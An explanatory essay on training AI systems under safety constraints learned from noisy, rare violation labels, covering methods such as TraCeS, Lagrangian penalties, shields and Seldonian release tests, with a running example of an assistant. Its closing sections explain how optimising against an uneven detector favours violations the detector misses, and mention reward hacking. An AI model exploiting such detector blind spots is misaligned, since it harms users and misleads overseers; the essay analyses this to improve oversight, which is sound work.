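A detector labels every conversation, but some of its labels are wrong. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to train on such labels when the error rates are known. Both change the loss, the number training tries to minimise, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels.

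Forward correction adds the detector's errors to the model's prediction before comparing it with the label. If the model gives a conversation a probability q of containing a violation, the probability of a flag is

sq + (1 − c)(1 − q),

where s is the detector's sensitivity and c its specificity. This is the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to one conversation at a time instead of to the total. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, a kind of conversation that the detector flags 40% of the time has a violation probability of about 50%, and one that it flags 0.1% of the time has a probability of zero. Setting c to 1 and s to the reporting rate gives Elkan and Noto's formula, so positive-unlabelled learning is the special case in which no label is a false alarm.

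Backward correction reweights the loss and leaves the prediction unchanged. Let L₁ be the ordinary loss if the conversation contained a violation and L₀ the loss if it did not. For the same detector, the corrected loss on a flagged conversation is about 1.25L₁ − 0.25L₀. The extra weight on L₁ makes up for violations the detector missed, and the negative term cancels the loss those violations add when they are labeled harmless. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on true labels. In their image and text experiments, Patrini and colleagues got better results from forward correction, which avoids inverting the matrix of error rates, a step that can be numerically unstable.

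Patrini and colleagues can also estimate the error rates from the noisy labels alone, if the data include "perfect examples", which belong to a class with certainty. For a conversation that certainly contained a violation, the predicted chance of a flag is the detector's sensitivity. Estimating the error rates was the weakest part of their method. When violations are rare, a tiny error in the estimated specificity would distort the training loss, as it distorts a corrected count.

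Both corrections assume that the detector's error rates are the same for all harmless conversations and the same for all violations. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations about chemotherapy because they mention large doses of toxic drugs. Forward correction using the detector's overall specificity would give these conversations a violation probability of about 12%, and the assistant would learn to avoid the subject even though it had done nothing wrong. Patrini and colleagues say that little is known about learning when errors depend on the content.

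### One verdict for many steps

Reinforcement learning needs a cost for each step, but a reviewer may report only that an episode contained something unacceptable. Working out which steps were responsible is called credit assignment.

Chirra and colleagues infer the cost when the cost limit is known and each step is either safe or unsafe. The algorithm cuts each episode into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. The chance that a segment is safe is the product of the chances that each of its steps is safe. This product is hard to train on because it shrinks quickly as the segment gets longer. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is about 0.00004.

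The method copies each segment's label onto all of its steps and trains a classifier on the individual steps. A step receives a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise. Some safe steps therefore receive a cost of 1. For example, cars often brake hard before a collision, so hard braking might occur in 500 unsafe segments and 300 safe ones, which would give it a cost of 1. A truly unsafe step always receives a cost of 1, because it never occurs in a segment marked safe. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, so a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within the true limit.

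This guarantee requires an evaluator who never misses a violation and has seen every kind of step. If the evaluator missed 60% of unsafe segments, a step that was always unsafe would appear more often in segments marked safe than in segments marked unsafe, so the method would assign it a cost of 0. At the assistant's reporting rate of 5%, the method would classify almost every violation as safe.

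Chirra and colleagues simulated the evaluator with a program that knew the true cost. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, their method performed about 80% as well as the best run of an algorithm that was given the true cost. To save labels, they showed the evaluator only episodes with enough states it had not seen before. This took about 1,950 queries on average in one comparison. In several tasks, however, they needed a label for every step, in some cases because the robot touched small obstacles only briefly. In the driving tasks, the untrained policy was so unsafe that the evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe, leaving the classifier no safe segments for comparison.

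### How TraCeS works

A fixed limit can also be hard to specify. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) give the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be acceptable at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. Their method learns from "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels without being given the cost or the limit.

A label in TraCeS shows whether a violation has occurred by a certain step in an episode. If an episode was acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation occurred somewhere from step 21 to step 40. Low and colleagues assume that nothing later in the episode can undo a violation.

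#### Factors and training

A neural network reads the episode one step at a time and keeps a summary of what has happened so far. For each step it produces a factor F between 0 and 1. The estimated chance that no violation has occurred by step T is the product

q = F₁ × F₂ × … × F_T.

The closer a step's factor is to 1, the less evidence of a violation the step added. Because no factor exceeds 1, the estimated chance can never rise. The summary lets the same action have different factors in different situations, as the pothole example requires.

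The network trains on the labels with cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The loss is −ln q if the reviewer accepted the episode up to that point and −ln(1 − q) if the reviewer rejected it. Training moves the factors towards 1 for steps that occur in many accepted episodes, because a low factor there would raise the loss, and lowers them for steps that occur mostly in rejected episodes.

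#### From factors to a cost

TraCeS multiplies the factors of an episode's steps, but a constrained Markov decision process adds up costs. Low and colleagues therefore define the surrogate cost of a step as −ln F, where F is the step's factor, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For example, if an episode has three steps with factors of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.98, their surrogate costs are about 0.01, 0.51 and 0.02, which add up to about 0.54.

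| Step | Factor | Chance of no violation so far | Surrogate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.511 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.582 | 0.020 |
| Whole episode | | 0.582 | 0.541 |

The middle step accounts for 94% of the cost. The training loss would be 0.54 if the reviewer accepted this episode and 0.87 if the reviewer rejected it.

The developer chooses the share of episodes that should be acceptable, here 90%. The requirement is that the average of q over the policy's episodes be at least 0.9. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

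E[ln q] ≤ ln E[q].

If E[ln q] is at least ln 0.9, then E[q] must be at least 0.9. Since −ln q is the sum of the surrogate costs, the developer can require

E[total surrogate cost] ≤ −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

This has the standard form of a cost limit, so existing algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning can use it. The example episode's cost is five times the limit, but the limit applies to the average across episodes. If all other episodes had a cost of 0.01, up to about 18% of episodes could be like this one without the average exceeding the limit.

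The inequality makes the constraint stricter than the developer asked for, sometimes by a lot. Low and colleagues cap the cost of a single step at 7, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.001. If each unacceptable episode cost 7, all from one step, and all other episodes cost nothing, only 1.5% of episodes could be unacceptable, although the requirement permits 10%. This margin doesn't protect against a network that rates dangerous episodes as likely to be acceptable. It also shrinks if the algorithm discounts later costs, because late violations then count for less.

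#### Which episodes to label

The policy changes during training and reaches situations the network was not trained on, so the network needs new labels. For each step, the network predicts a range of possible costs instead of a single value. TraCeS divides the standard deviation of an episode's total cost by its mean and asks the reviewer to label the episodes with the highest ratios. An episode with a cost of 0.5 ± 0.4 would be labeled before one with a cost of 2.0 ± 0.4, because its ratio is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2.

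With 1,000 labelled episodes per run, choosing episodes this way kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 test tasks, while choosing them at random exceeded the limit on two.

### The TraCeS experiments

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks, such as running fast without exceeding a speed limit or circling without leaving a marked area. An episode was acceptable if it had at most 25 unsafe steps. Which steps were unsafe was hidden from the learner, but a program with access to that information supplied labels, usually one every 20 steps.

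TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on every task, using about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes per task. These counts exclude the labelled episodes that Low and colleagues used to train the network before the policy started learning. An episode of 1,000 steps could supply 50 labels, so there were many more labels than episodes.

A simpler network that also had to learn both the cost and the limit exceeded the limit on 7 of the 12 tasks. On the Hopper robot, its average cost was 284, compared with 17 for TraCeS. But it stayed within the limit on the other five and earned more reward than TraCeS on four of them, though two of the differences were very small. It also used fewer labelled episodes on two of the 12 tasks.

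Chirra and colleagues' method, which was given the limit, ran on eight of the tasks and exceeded the limit on one. It beat TraCeS on both reward and safety in two tasks. In one of these, Walker2d, it earned a reward of 2,798 with an average cost of 0.3, compared with 2,211 and 24.1 for TraCeS, but it used almost three times as many labelled episodes.

A standard algorithm that was given the true cost and the limit went over the limit on five tasks. TraCeS had a better record, but this isn't evidence that its learned cost is better than the true one. It more likely did better because its limit was stricter, by Jensen's inequality. The main results are also averages, which don't show how many episodes were acceptable. On one task the average cost was 24.7, so many episodes may have been over the limit of 25.

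#### Noisy and sparse labels

Low and colleagues then gave each label a fixed chance of being wrong, with 1,000 labelled episodes per run. The table gives the average cost, which should be at most 25.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

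They describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which is fair for three of the tasks. On Hopper, the cost was already a third over the limit when 5% of labels were wrong. Hopper's results also varied greatly between runs, which may explain why the cost was lower at 10% than at 5%. On AntRun, label errors mostly made the policy more cautious, and the reward fell by more than a third at the highest noise level.

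Fewer labels per episode also made the problem harder. User reports usually provide a single label at the end of an episode. With this kind of label for 5,000 episodes, the average cost was 50.8 on HalfCheetah and 26.6 on AntRun, while two other tasks stayed within the limit.

In the only test with human labels, one person judged whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled episodes per run, the TraCeS robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 test episodes, compared with 15 for Chirra and colleagues' method and 10 for the simpler network. The difference between 20 and 15 could easily be due to chance, and the TraCeS robot still fell in a third of its episodes, which is far too often for violations to count as rare.

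#### Comparisons instead of verdicts

Li and colleagues also learn both the cost and the limit, but they ask people which of two episodes is safer as well as whether each is safe. In the usual model for such comparisons, Bradley–Terry, the probability of preferring one episode depends on the difference between their costs. Li and colleagues argue that this model underestimates the cost of severe violations. Once it gives a crash a cost 10 points higher than a normal drive, it already predicts the right preference with a probability of 99.995%, so training barely raises the cost further, even if the true difference is 99 points.

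The order of the episodes is then correct, but the average is wrong. If nine drives cost 1 each and a crash costs 100, the average is 10.9. If the learned cost of the crash is only 11, the average is 2, and a system with a limit of 5 would appear safe. Li and colleagues correct for this by pushing the cost of unsafe episodes above a positive margin instead of just above the limit. They prove that the margin makes high costs more common in the learned distribution. This reduces the underestimate, but the proof does not show that the learned costs match the true ones.

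### Finding the cause within an episode

If a verdict changes at step 40, an earlier step may have caused the harm. Suppose the assistant mistakes a patient's weight in pounds for kilograms in its second message and recommends an overdose in its ninth. The user would probably reject the ninth message, and a method that penalized only that message might teach the assistant to refuse questions about doses instead of checking the units.

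In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) try to spread the cost back to earlier steps. They train a network to predict from the episode so far whether a violation will occur, and define the cost of each step as the change in that prediction. If the prediction for an unsafe episode goes from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.8 over three steps, the costs are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and they add the remaining 0.2 to the last step so that the total is 1. Every episode keeps its original total, so the same policies satisfy the constraint as before.

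That result holds even if the network predicts badly, so it doesn't guarantee that the cost is on the right step. Gelo and colleagues say their method finds statistical links, not causal ones, and identifies risky situations rather than the actions that make them dangerous. The method is still useful for existing logs because, unlike TraCeS, it doesn't need new labels during training. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, it cut violations about fivefold using 5,000 recorded episodes per task. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of a violation by up to 15 steps or reversed a fifth of the verdicts in the driving task, violations rose less than with the comparison methods.

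Work on AI agents suggests that finding the cause of a failure is difficult. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, observe that later steps can look worse than the original mistake because they inherit its effects. They use the model's attention patterns, which indicate what each step drew on, to reassign blame to earlier steps. In *My FAULT* (2026), another language model reviewed 300 failures and marked the earliest step in each whose correction would probably have prevented the failure. The training method under test gave its largest penalty to that step in 82 cases, or 27%. This was much better than chance, but in the other 218 cases the agent was trained most strongly to avoid a different step. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark that includes unsafe actions, also finds attribution difficult when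 a cause and its effect are many steps apart.

### When there are only a few violations

Violations are much more common in the robot tasks than in the assistant's conversations. An untrained robot breaks its constraint constantly, so a few thousand labelled episodes contain plenty of both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A few thousand of the assistant's conversations would probably contain no violations. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider the same problem a major obstacle to making self-driving cars safe with deep learning, because dangerous events are rare and can occur in a vast number of situations.

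A classifier that calls every conversation safe would be right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy doesn't show whether it has learned anything. Neural networks usually train on small random batches of examples. With batches of 1,000 conversations, only about one batch in ten would contain any violation, and from the other nine the network would learn only to predict lower risks. Giving violations more weight in the loss compensates for their small number, but it adds no information about kinds of violation that are missing from the data.

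With only a handful of examples, chance patterns are also hard to tell from real ones. Suppose a classifier can use 1,000 irrelevant features, each occurring independently in half of all conversations. About 31 of them would appear in all five reported violations by chance. The classifier could assign a high risk to conversations with those features, and five examples are too few to reveal the mistake. If it caught four of five violations held out for testing, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 28% to over 99%.

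Label errors that do little damage in the robot tasks would do serious damage here. If 5% of the labels on the assistant's million conversations were wrong, only about one in 500 conversations labelled as violations would really contain one. The TraCeS noise tests don't cover this case, because unacceptable episodes are common in them.

TraCeS's way of choosing episodes to label helps only if the network is uncertain about the dangerous ones. If the network has never been trained on a certain kind of violation, it may confidently rate that kind as safe, and TraCeS would then never choose those episodes for labeling. Developers can deliberately provoke violations in tests to get more examples, but those examples would cover only the kinds of violation that the testers thought of.

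The assumption that violations are permanent fits collisions better than conversations. If the assistant recommends an overdose and corrects itself in the next message, the user may never be harmed. In TraCeS, the label would stay "unacceptable" and the correction could not raise the estimated chance of safety, so correcting itself would not help the assistant satisfy the constraint. Labels after the first violation are also all the same, so they don't train the network to assign a high cost to a second violation in the same episode. A developer could instead label the conversation once, at its end, but TraCeS did worse with a single final label. That label may also be missing when the harm appears months later.

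### Learning from safe demonstrations

If violations are too rare to learn from, a developer can try to learn the constraint from safe behaviour instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the field as using demonstrations by experts to infer the constraints they follow. For example, if every experienced driver avoids a short cut that would save five minutes, a rule or danger probably makes it unacceptable.

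The inference depends on knowing what the experts wanted. Drivers might avoid the short cut because it is forbidden, or because they prefer the view on the longer road. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. The algorithm trains a policy under its current constraints, adds constraints where the policy does things the experts do not, and repeats these steps until the policy matches the experts.

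*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) applies positive-unlabelled learning with the roles reversed. The safe demonstrations are the positives, and the learner's own attempts are unlabelled because some of them may be safe too. The algorithm treats attempts far from any demonstration as unsafe and trains a classifier to separate them from the demonstrations. But an unusual action may be safe, so the learner can become too cautious. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses this by balancing caution against the chance of high rewards from steps that may be unsafe.

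Demonstrations require no examples of harm, so they are useful when violations are rare, but somebody has to know that they are safe. The assistant has a huge number of unreported conversations, and 95 of them contain violations. An algorithm that finds the smallest set of constraints consistent with all of these conversations would permit the dangerous advice in those 95.

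## Enforcing a constraint that is known only approximately

After estimating the cost, developers still have to make the system keep it within a limit. The main methods for doing this differ in when they act and what information they need.

| Method | Rule | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian penalty | Raise the penalty on cost while the measured cost is over the limit | A cost measurement in every round of training, and tolerance for violations along the way |
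| Safe exploration | Act only where an upper bound on the cost is within the limit | A safe starting point and unbiased measurements |
| Shield | Block any action that could lead to a violation | An explicit rule and a model of what each action leads to |
| Seldonian test | Release the system only if it passes a statistical test on held-out data | Many fresh labelled episodes that resemble actual use |

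### Average, chance and step-wise limits

Suppose a delivery robot's cost at each step, cₜ, is the force in newtons with which it hits something, and any hit above 5 newtons is a violation. A developer could set any of these limits:

- Average cost: E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ 10, so the hits on a trip add up to at most 10 newtons on average.
- Chance of any violation: P(cₜ > 5 at some step) ≤ 0.05, so at most 5% of trips contain a violation.
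- Cost at every step: cₜ ≤ 5 for all t, so no trip contains a violation.

| Policy | Average total per trip | Trips with a violation | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80-newton hit on 1 trip in 10 | 8 | 10% | Average only |
| One 80-newton hit on 1 trip in 50 | 1.6 | 2% | Average and chance |
| Three 4-newton touches on every trip | 12 | 0% | Chance and step-wise |

The average limit would permit an 80-newton hit on up to one trip in eight. The step-wise limit rules out such hits but doesn't restrict small costs that add up, so the third policy exceeds the average limit without ever violating the step-wise limit.

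*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports the first kind of failure in a simulated double pendulum. Algorithms that limited the average cost learned policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost was within the budget, but some episodes went well over it.

One method includes the remaining budget in the state, so that the policy can act more cautiously as the budget runs out. The budget starts at the limit and shrinks by the cost of each step. Once it falls below zero, every further step brings a large fixed penalty. In a pendulum task, every test episode stayed within the budget, while in a harder navigation task a few did not. The method doesn't prevent violations during training, and it depends on an accurate cost signal.

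### Adjusting a penalty during training

Lagrangian methods enforce an average limit with the adjustable penalty weight λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this approach often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. The full update rule keeps the weight from falling below zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J − b)),

where J is the measured average cost, b the limit and K a step size.

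This rule tends to make the cost swing above and below the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that λ responds to the accumulated excess cost. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too strong, and the cost keeps falling. λ then declines until the penalty is too weak and the cost rises over the limit again.

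They borrow a solution from engineering, the PID controller, which adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P(J − b) + K_I I + K_D D).

I is the accumulated excess, D is the increase in cost since the previous round (or zero if the cost fell), and each K sets the strength of its term. The first term responds immediately to the current excess. The last term can raise the penalty before the limit is broken, for example when the cost jumps from 20 to 24 with a limit of 25. In simulated robot tasks, the first term damped most of the swings, and in one task the last term removed the initial overshoot.

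Rare violations make this feedback very noisy. Suppose the assistant's limit is 1 violation in 10,000 conversations, its true rate is twice that, and each round of training measures 1,000 conversations. About 82% of rounds would contain no violation. The basic rule would lower λ slightly after each of these rounds and raise it sharply after the others, so λ would still rise on average. The D term, however, would react to each chance violation as if the violation rate had suddenly increased. Stooke and colleagues smooth their measurements to reduce such noise, but smoothing also slows the response.

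Delay has a similar effect. If harm takes ten rounds to appear, λ responds to a policy that training has already replaced. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a common smoothed version of the penalty starts only after the average cost has exceeded the limit, and later still if cost estimates are delayed. They calculate a second average that gives more weight to high-reward episodes, and start the penalty when the sum of the two averages exceeds the limit. With a limit of 25, an ordinary average of 15 and a weighted average of 18 would already trigger the penalty. This works as a safety margin, but it cannot reveal a cost that nobody has measured yet.

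A single λ also works poorly for step-wise limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single λ combines the risks of all states into one constraint, so it cannot guarantee safety in any particular state. A neural network can give each state its own penalty weight, but this tends to worsen the swings during training.

### Exploring within a confidence bound

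In safe exploration, the system must respect the limit while it is still learning. It may take an action only if

ĉ + w ≤ b,

where ĉ is the average cost observed so far and w is a margin for uncertainty. If costs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of w = √(ln(1/δ)/2n) after n independent observations, where δ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose the limit is 0.20, the observed average is 0.10 and δ is 5%. After 100 observations the upper bound is 0.22, so the rule forbids the action. If the average is still 0.10 after 200 observations, the bound is 0.19 and the rule allows it.

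The rule doesn't cover where the first 100 observations come from. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that an agent with no prior information may only be able to guess which of two actions leads to disaster. Work on safe exploration therefore assumes that the agent knows the constraint in advance, has a safe fallback action, can ask for help, or can decline to act. With such an assumption, zero violation is possible. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), for example, proves zero violation in every episode for an agent that already has a safe policy, which it needs to use less and less often.

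#### Yes-or-no judgments

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safe-exploration method that uses people's yes-or-no judgments instead of measured costs. The method assumes a known relation between an episode's safety margin (its distance from the limit) and the share p of people who accept it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the margin is ln(p/(1 − p)), so an episode that 73% of people accept has a margin of about 1, and one that half accept has a margin of 0.

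The algorithm averages the margins of many episodes and subtracts an allowance for error. It then maximises

reward + η log(margin),

where η sets the strength of the second term. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so halving the margin doubles the push away from the limit. The algorithm also keeps each update small enough that the margin can't shrink by more than half.

Over 2,000 rounds of a simulated problem with three constraints, the method never tried a policy that broke a limit. A Lagrangian method broke at least one limit in about two thirds of rounds, though it came closer to the best possible reward. The first method's guarantee holds with high probability, requires a safe starting policy, and covers only limits on averages, so individual episodes may still be unsafe.

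The approach also requires many human answers. In the leading term of Chen and colleagues' estimate, halving the permitted gap to the best policy multiplies the number required by 256. More answers would not help if people consistently overlooked a type of harm, because the calculated margin would be too large.

#### Total violation without a safe starting point

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, drop the assumption that the agent knows any safe actions. It must then try some actions before it knows their cost, so zero violation is impossible. They measure the total violation over T steps as

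Σₜ max(0, c(sₜ) − τ),

where c(sₜ) is the average cost of the state at step t and τ is the limit. Only the excess counts, so a very safe step cannot make up for a dangerous one.

Xiong and colleagues' algorithm reverses the cautious rule, treating a state as unsafe only when even the lower bound on its cost, ĉ − w, is above τ. The agent therefore starts by treating every state as safe and learns which ones to avoid from the costs it observes. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with T, the total violation grows no faster than √(ST), where S is the number of states. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

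A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. If a state exceeds the limit by g, the agent needs about 1/g² noisy observations to detect the excess. Each visit adds g to the total violation, so the total reaches about 1/g before the agent learns to stay away. A smaller excess therefore causes more total violation, but the agent makes only T visits, so the total also can't exceed gT. The two amounts are equal when g = 1/√T, which gives a worst case of about √T.

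When T increases from 10,000 to 1,000,000, this bound grows tenfold, so the average violation per step that it allows falls to a tenth. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, the agent can identify them all, and the total violation almost stops growing. The bound applies to the total size of the violations, not their number, so an agent could exceed the limit by a tiny amount at every step and still satisfy the bound.

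*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to costs that depend on the action as well as the state. Total violation still grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but it grows much more slowly when unsafe actions clearly exceed the limit.

#### Bias, changing constraints and delay

Xiong and colleagues assume that the agent receives a cost signal at every step and that the signal's errors average to zero. A detector that misses half of all violations breaks this assumption. If a state's true cost is 1.5 times the threshold τ, the agent observes an average of 0.75τ and treats the state as safe however often it visits. The total violation then grows in proportion to T instead of √T.

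*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies repeated choices among a fixed set of options under a constraint that may change over time. It obtains a bound of about √T + C, where T is the number of rounds and C measures how far the constraint departs from a fixed one. If the constraint departs by a similar amount in a constant share of rounds, C grows in proportion to T and dominates the bound.

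Some costs arrive late. *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (2022) handles this by counting only the costs that appear within a fixed number of rounds. The algorithm's total violation still grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but it would never learn to avoid an action whose harm always appeared after the cut-off.

### Blocking actions at run time

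A shield checks each action before the system takes it and blocks or replaces an unsafe one. The developer can calculate which actions to allow by working backwards from the violations, as Xiong and colleagues' algorithm does with its estimates:

- A state is unsafe if it breaks the rule, or if every available action could lead to an unsafe state.
- An action is allowed only if none of the states it could lead to is unsafe.

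Suppose a moving car needs two steps to stop. If it is one step from a wall, it will crash whatever it does, so the shield treats that position as unsafe even though the car hasn't crashed yet. When the car is two steps from the wall, the shield allows only braking.

A shield can therefore enforce a step-wise limit even if training produced a dangerous policy. But Low and colleagues note that the shield needs an explicit specification of what is unsafe and a suitable model of the system. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, the shield will permit actions that lead to a crash. The shield also needs a safe action to fall back on, which may be harder to find on a motorway than when approaching a wall.

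Nobody can list all the unsafe states of a conversation, so a developer might use an automatic detector to check each reply before the user sees it. The detector in the running example would block four fifths of the violations if it worked as well then as it does afterwards. Its false flags make it poor at estimating the violation rate, but they are a minor nuisance here because they affect only one harmless conversation in 1,000.

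People can also teach a system what is unsafe. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), they only have to stop the robot when a run becomes unsafe, and the method is meant to work with about 25 unsafe examples. Even 25 is a lot when violations are rare. The assistant's users submit five true reports per million conversations, so collecting 25 would take five million.

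### Testing a system before release

A Seldonian algorithm returns a trained system only if it can show with high confidence that the system meets its constraint. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduced the idea. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply it to language models. The developer splits the data, trains a candidate on one part and measures its cost on the other. The candidate passes if

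average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m) ≤ limit,

where m is the number of test episodes and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence level. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the old system.

This test is unsuitable for rare violations recorded as 0 or 1. If 100 test conversations contain no violations, the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero and the candidate passes any limit. The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which requires a sample with many violations. Hoeffding's inequality is valid without that assumption, but using it to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 150 million episodes without a violation.

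#### The price of the test

An exact test for yes-or-no outcomes needs far fewer episodes. By the rule of three, about 30,000 episodes with no observed violations are enough for the same limit at 95% confidence, or 60,000 if the observer misses half of all violations. A detector with 99.9% specificity would raise about 60 false flags in those 60,000 episodes, and people would have to check each one before they could conclude that the test had found no violations.

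A safe system may still fail the test. If its true violation rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times lower than required, it has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 30,000 episodes. Allowing one violation lengthens the test to about 47,000 episodes but reduces this system's chance of failing to 8%.

The 95% confidence level also doesn't mean that 95% of the systems that pass are safe. Suppose developers test 100 candidates, of which 95 are just over the limit and five have a true rate of 1 in 100,000. About five of the unsafe candidates and four of the safe ones would pass. For the same reason, a developer who keeps retraining and testing new candidates will eventually get an unsafe one through. With 14 candidates just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is over 50%. To keep the overall risk at 5% across ten candidates, the developer would need about 53,000 fresh clean episodes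 for each.

Chittepu and colleagues make candidates more likely to pass the safety test by training them under a stricter limit than the test uses. In 30 trials, no candidate that passed was unsafe, but by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 10%, the rate the method allows. The test uses the same learned cost model as the training, so it cannot detect harm that the model does not measure. The guarantee also assumes that users' requests stay the same after release.

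#### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) tests the training data instead of the finished system. The method ranks recorded episodes by how safe they appear, selects the highest-ranked ones, and uses 200 yes-or-no labels to check the selection. It issues a certificate if it can show with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe. Otherwise, it returns a more cautious selection without a certificate.

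It issued certificates on four of 15 simulated robot tasks. The trained policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12 tasks, but the certificate doesn't cover the policies, and the labels in these experiments contained no errors. A share of one quarter is also far above the rates in the running example. Even if none of the 200 labels recorded a violation, they could only show that fewer than 1.5% of episodes were unsafe.

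### Optimising against an uneven detector

Each of these methods can fail if the detector catches some violations more reliably than others. Suppose a system can handle a type of request in two ways. Behaviour A causes a violation in 1 of 1,000 conversations, and the detector catches 90% of them. Behaviour B causes a violation in 5 of 1,000, but the detector catches only 10%.

| Per 1,000 conversations | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
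|---|---|---|
| True violations | 1 | 5 |
| Detected violations | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Missed violations | 0.1 | 4.5 |

Training that minimises detected violations selects B. If the system previously used only A, detected violations fall by 44% while true violations increase fivefold. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the training favours whatever produces fewer flags.

Using the same detector as a shield increases the difference. It would block most of A's violations but few of B's, so 45 times as many violations would reach users under B as under A. A release test with a limit of 0.6 detected violations per 1,000 would reject A and, with enough data, accept B.

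The problem comes from the detector's different sensitivity to the two kinds of violation. If it caught half of each kind, A would have 0.5 detected violations and B 2.5, so training would correctly select A. In the original example, catching more than 18% of B's violations would be enough for training to select A.

Training also makes earlier measurements of the detector's sensitivity out of date. If the system originally used A and B equally often, the true rate was 3 violations per 1,000 and the detector caught 23% of them. After training, the system uses only B, the true rate is 5 per 1,000, and the detector catches 10%. A developer who corrected the new count using the old 23% would estimate about 2.1 violations per 1,000 and wrongly conclude that the system had improved.

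Researchers already train agents against detectors. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), for example, a computer-use agent gets its safety reward only if a hazard detector finds nothing in the whole episode. Research on language models has shown more generally that a model can learn to exploit errors in a learned reward, a problem called reward hacking.

#### Fresh audits and separate detectors

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the new system's conversations. In 3,000 conversations, careful reviewers would expect to find about 3 violations under A and 15 under B. The developer can then train the detector on the violations it missed. But a substantial round of training can change the system's behaviour, so the developer needs a new audit after each one. At the assistant's rate of 1 violation in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 would usually contain none.

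A second detector that the developer never uses in training is a cheaper check. If it caught 60% of both kinds of violation, it would find 0.6 violations per 1,000 under A and 3 per 1,000 under B, which would expose the problem. But it has to make different mistakes from the first detector, and two detectors trained on the same labels may miss the same harms. The developer also has to use it sparingly, because choosing the best of 100 candidates by its results is a form of optimisation and would favour candidates whose violations it misses.

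#### Safety margins

A safety margin works if the developer knows the detector's lowest sensitivity for any behaviour. If this sensitivity is s and the limit on true violations is b, keeping detected violations below s × b keeps true violations below b. For example, if s is 10% and b is 2 per 1,000, detected violations must stay below 0.2 per 1,000.

This margin correctly rejects B, but it also rejects A, which is within the true limit. Loosening the margin would not help, because B has fewer detected violations than A, so any limit that accepts A also accepts B. A margin protects against a known amount of error, but determining which behaviour is safer requires better detection.

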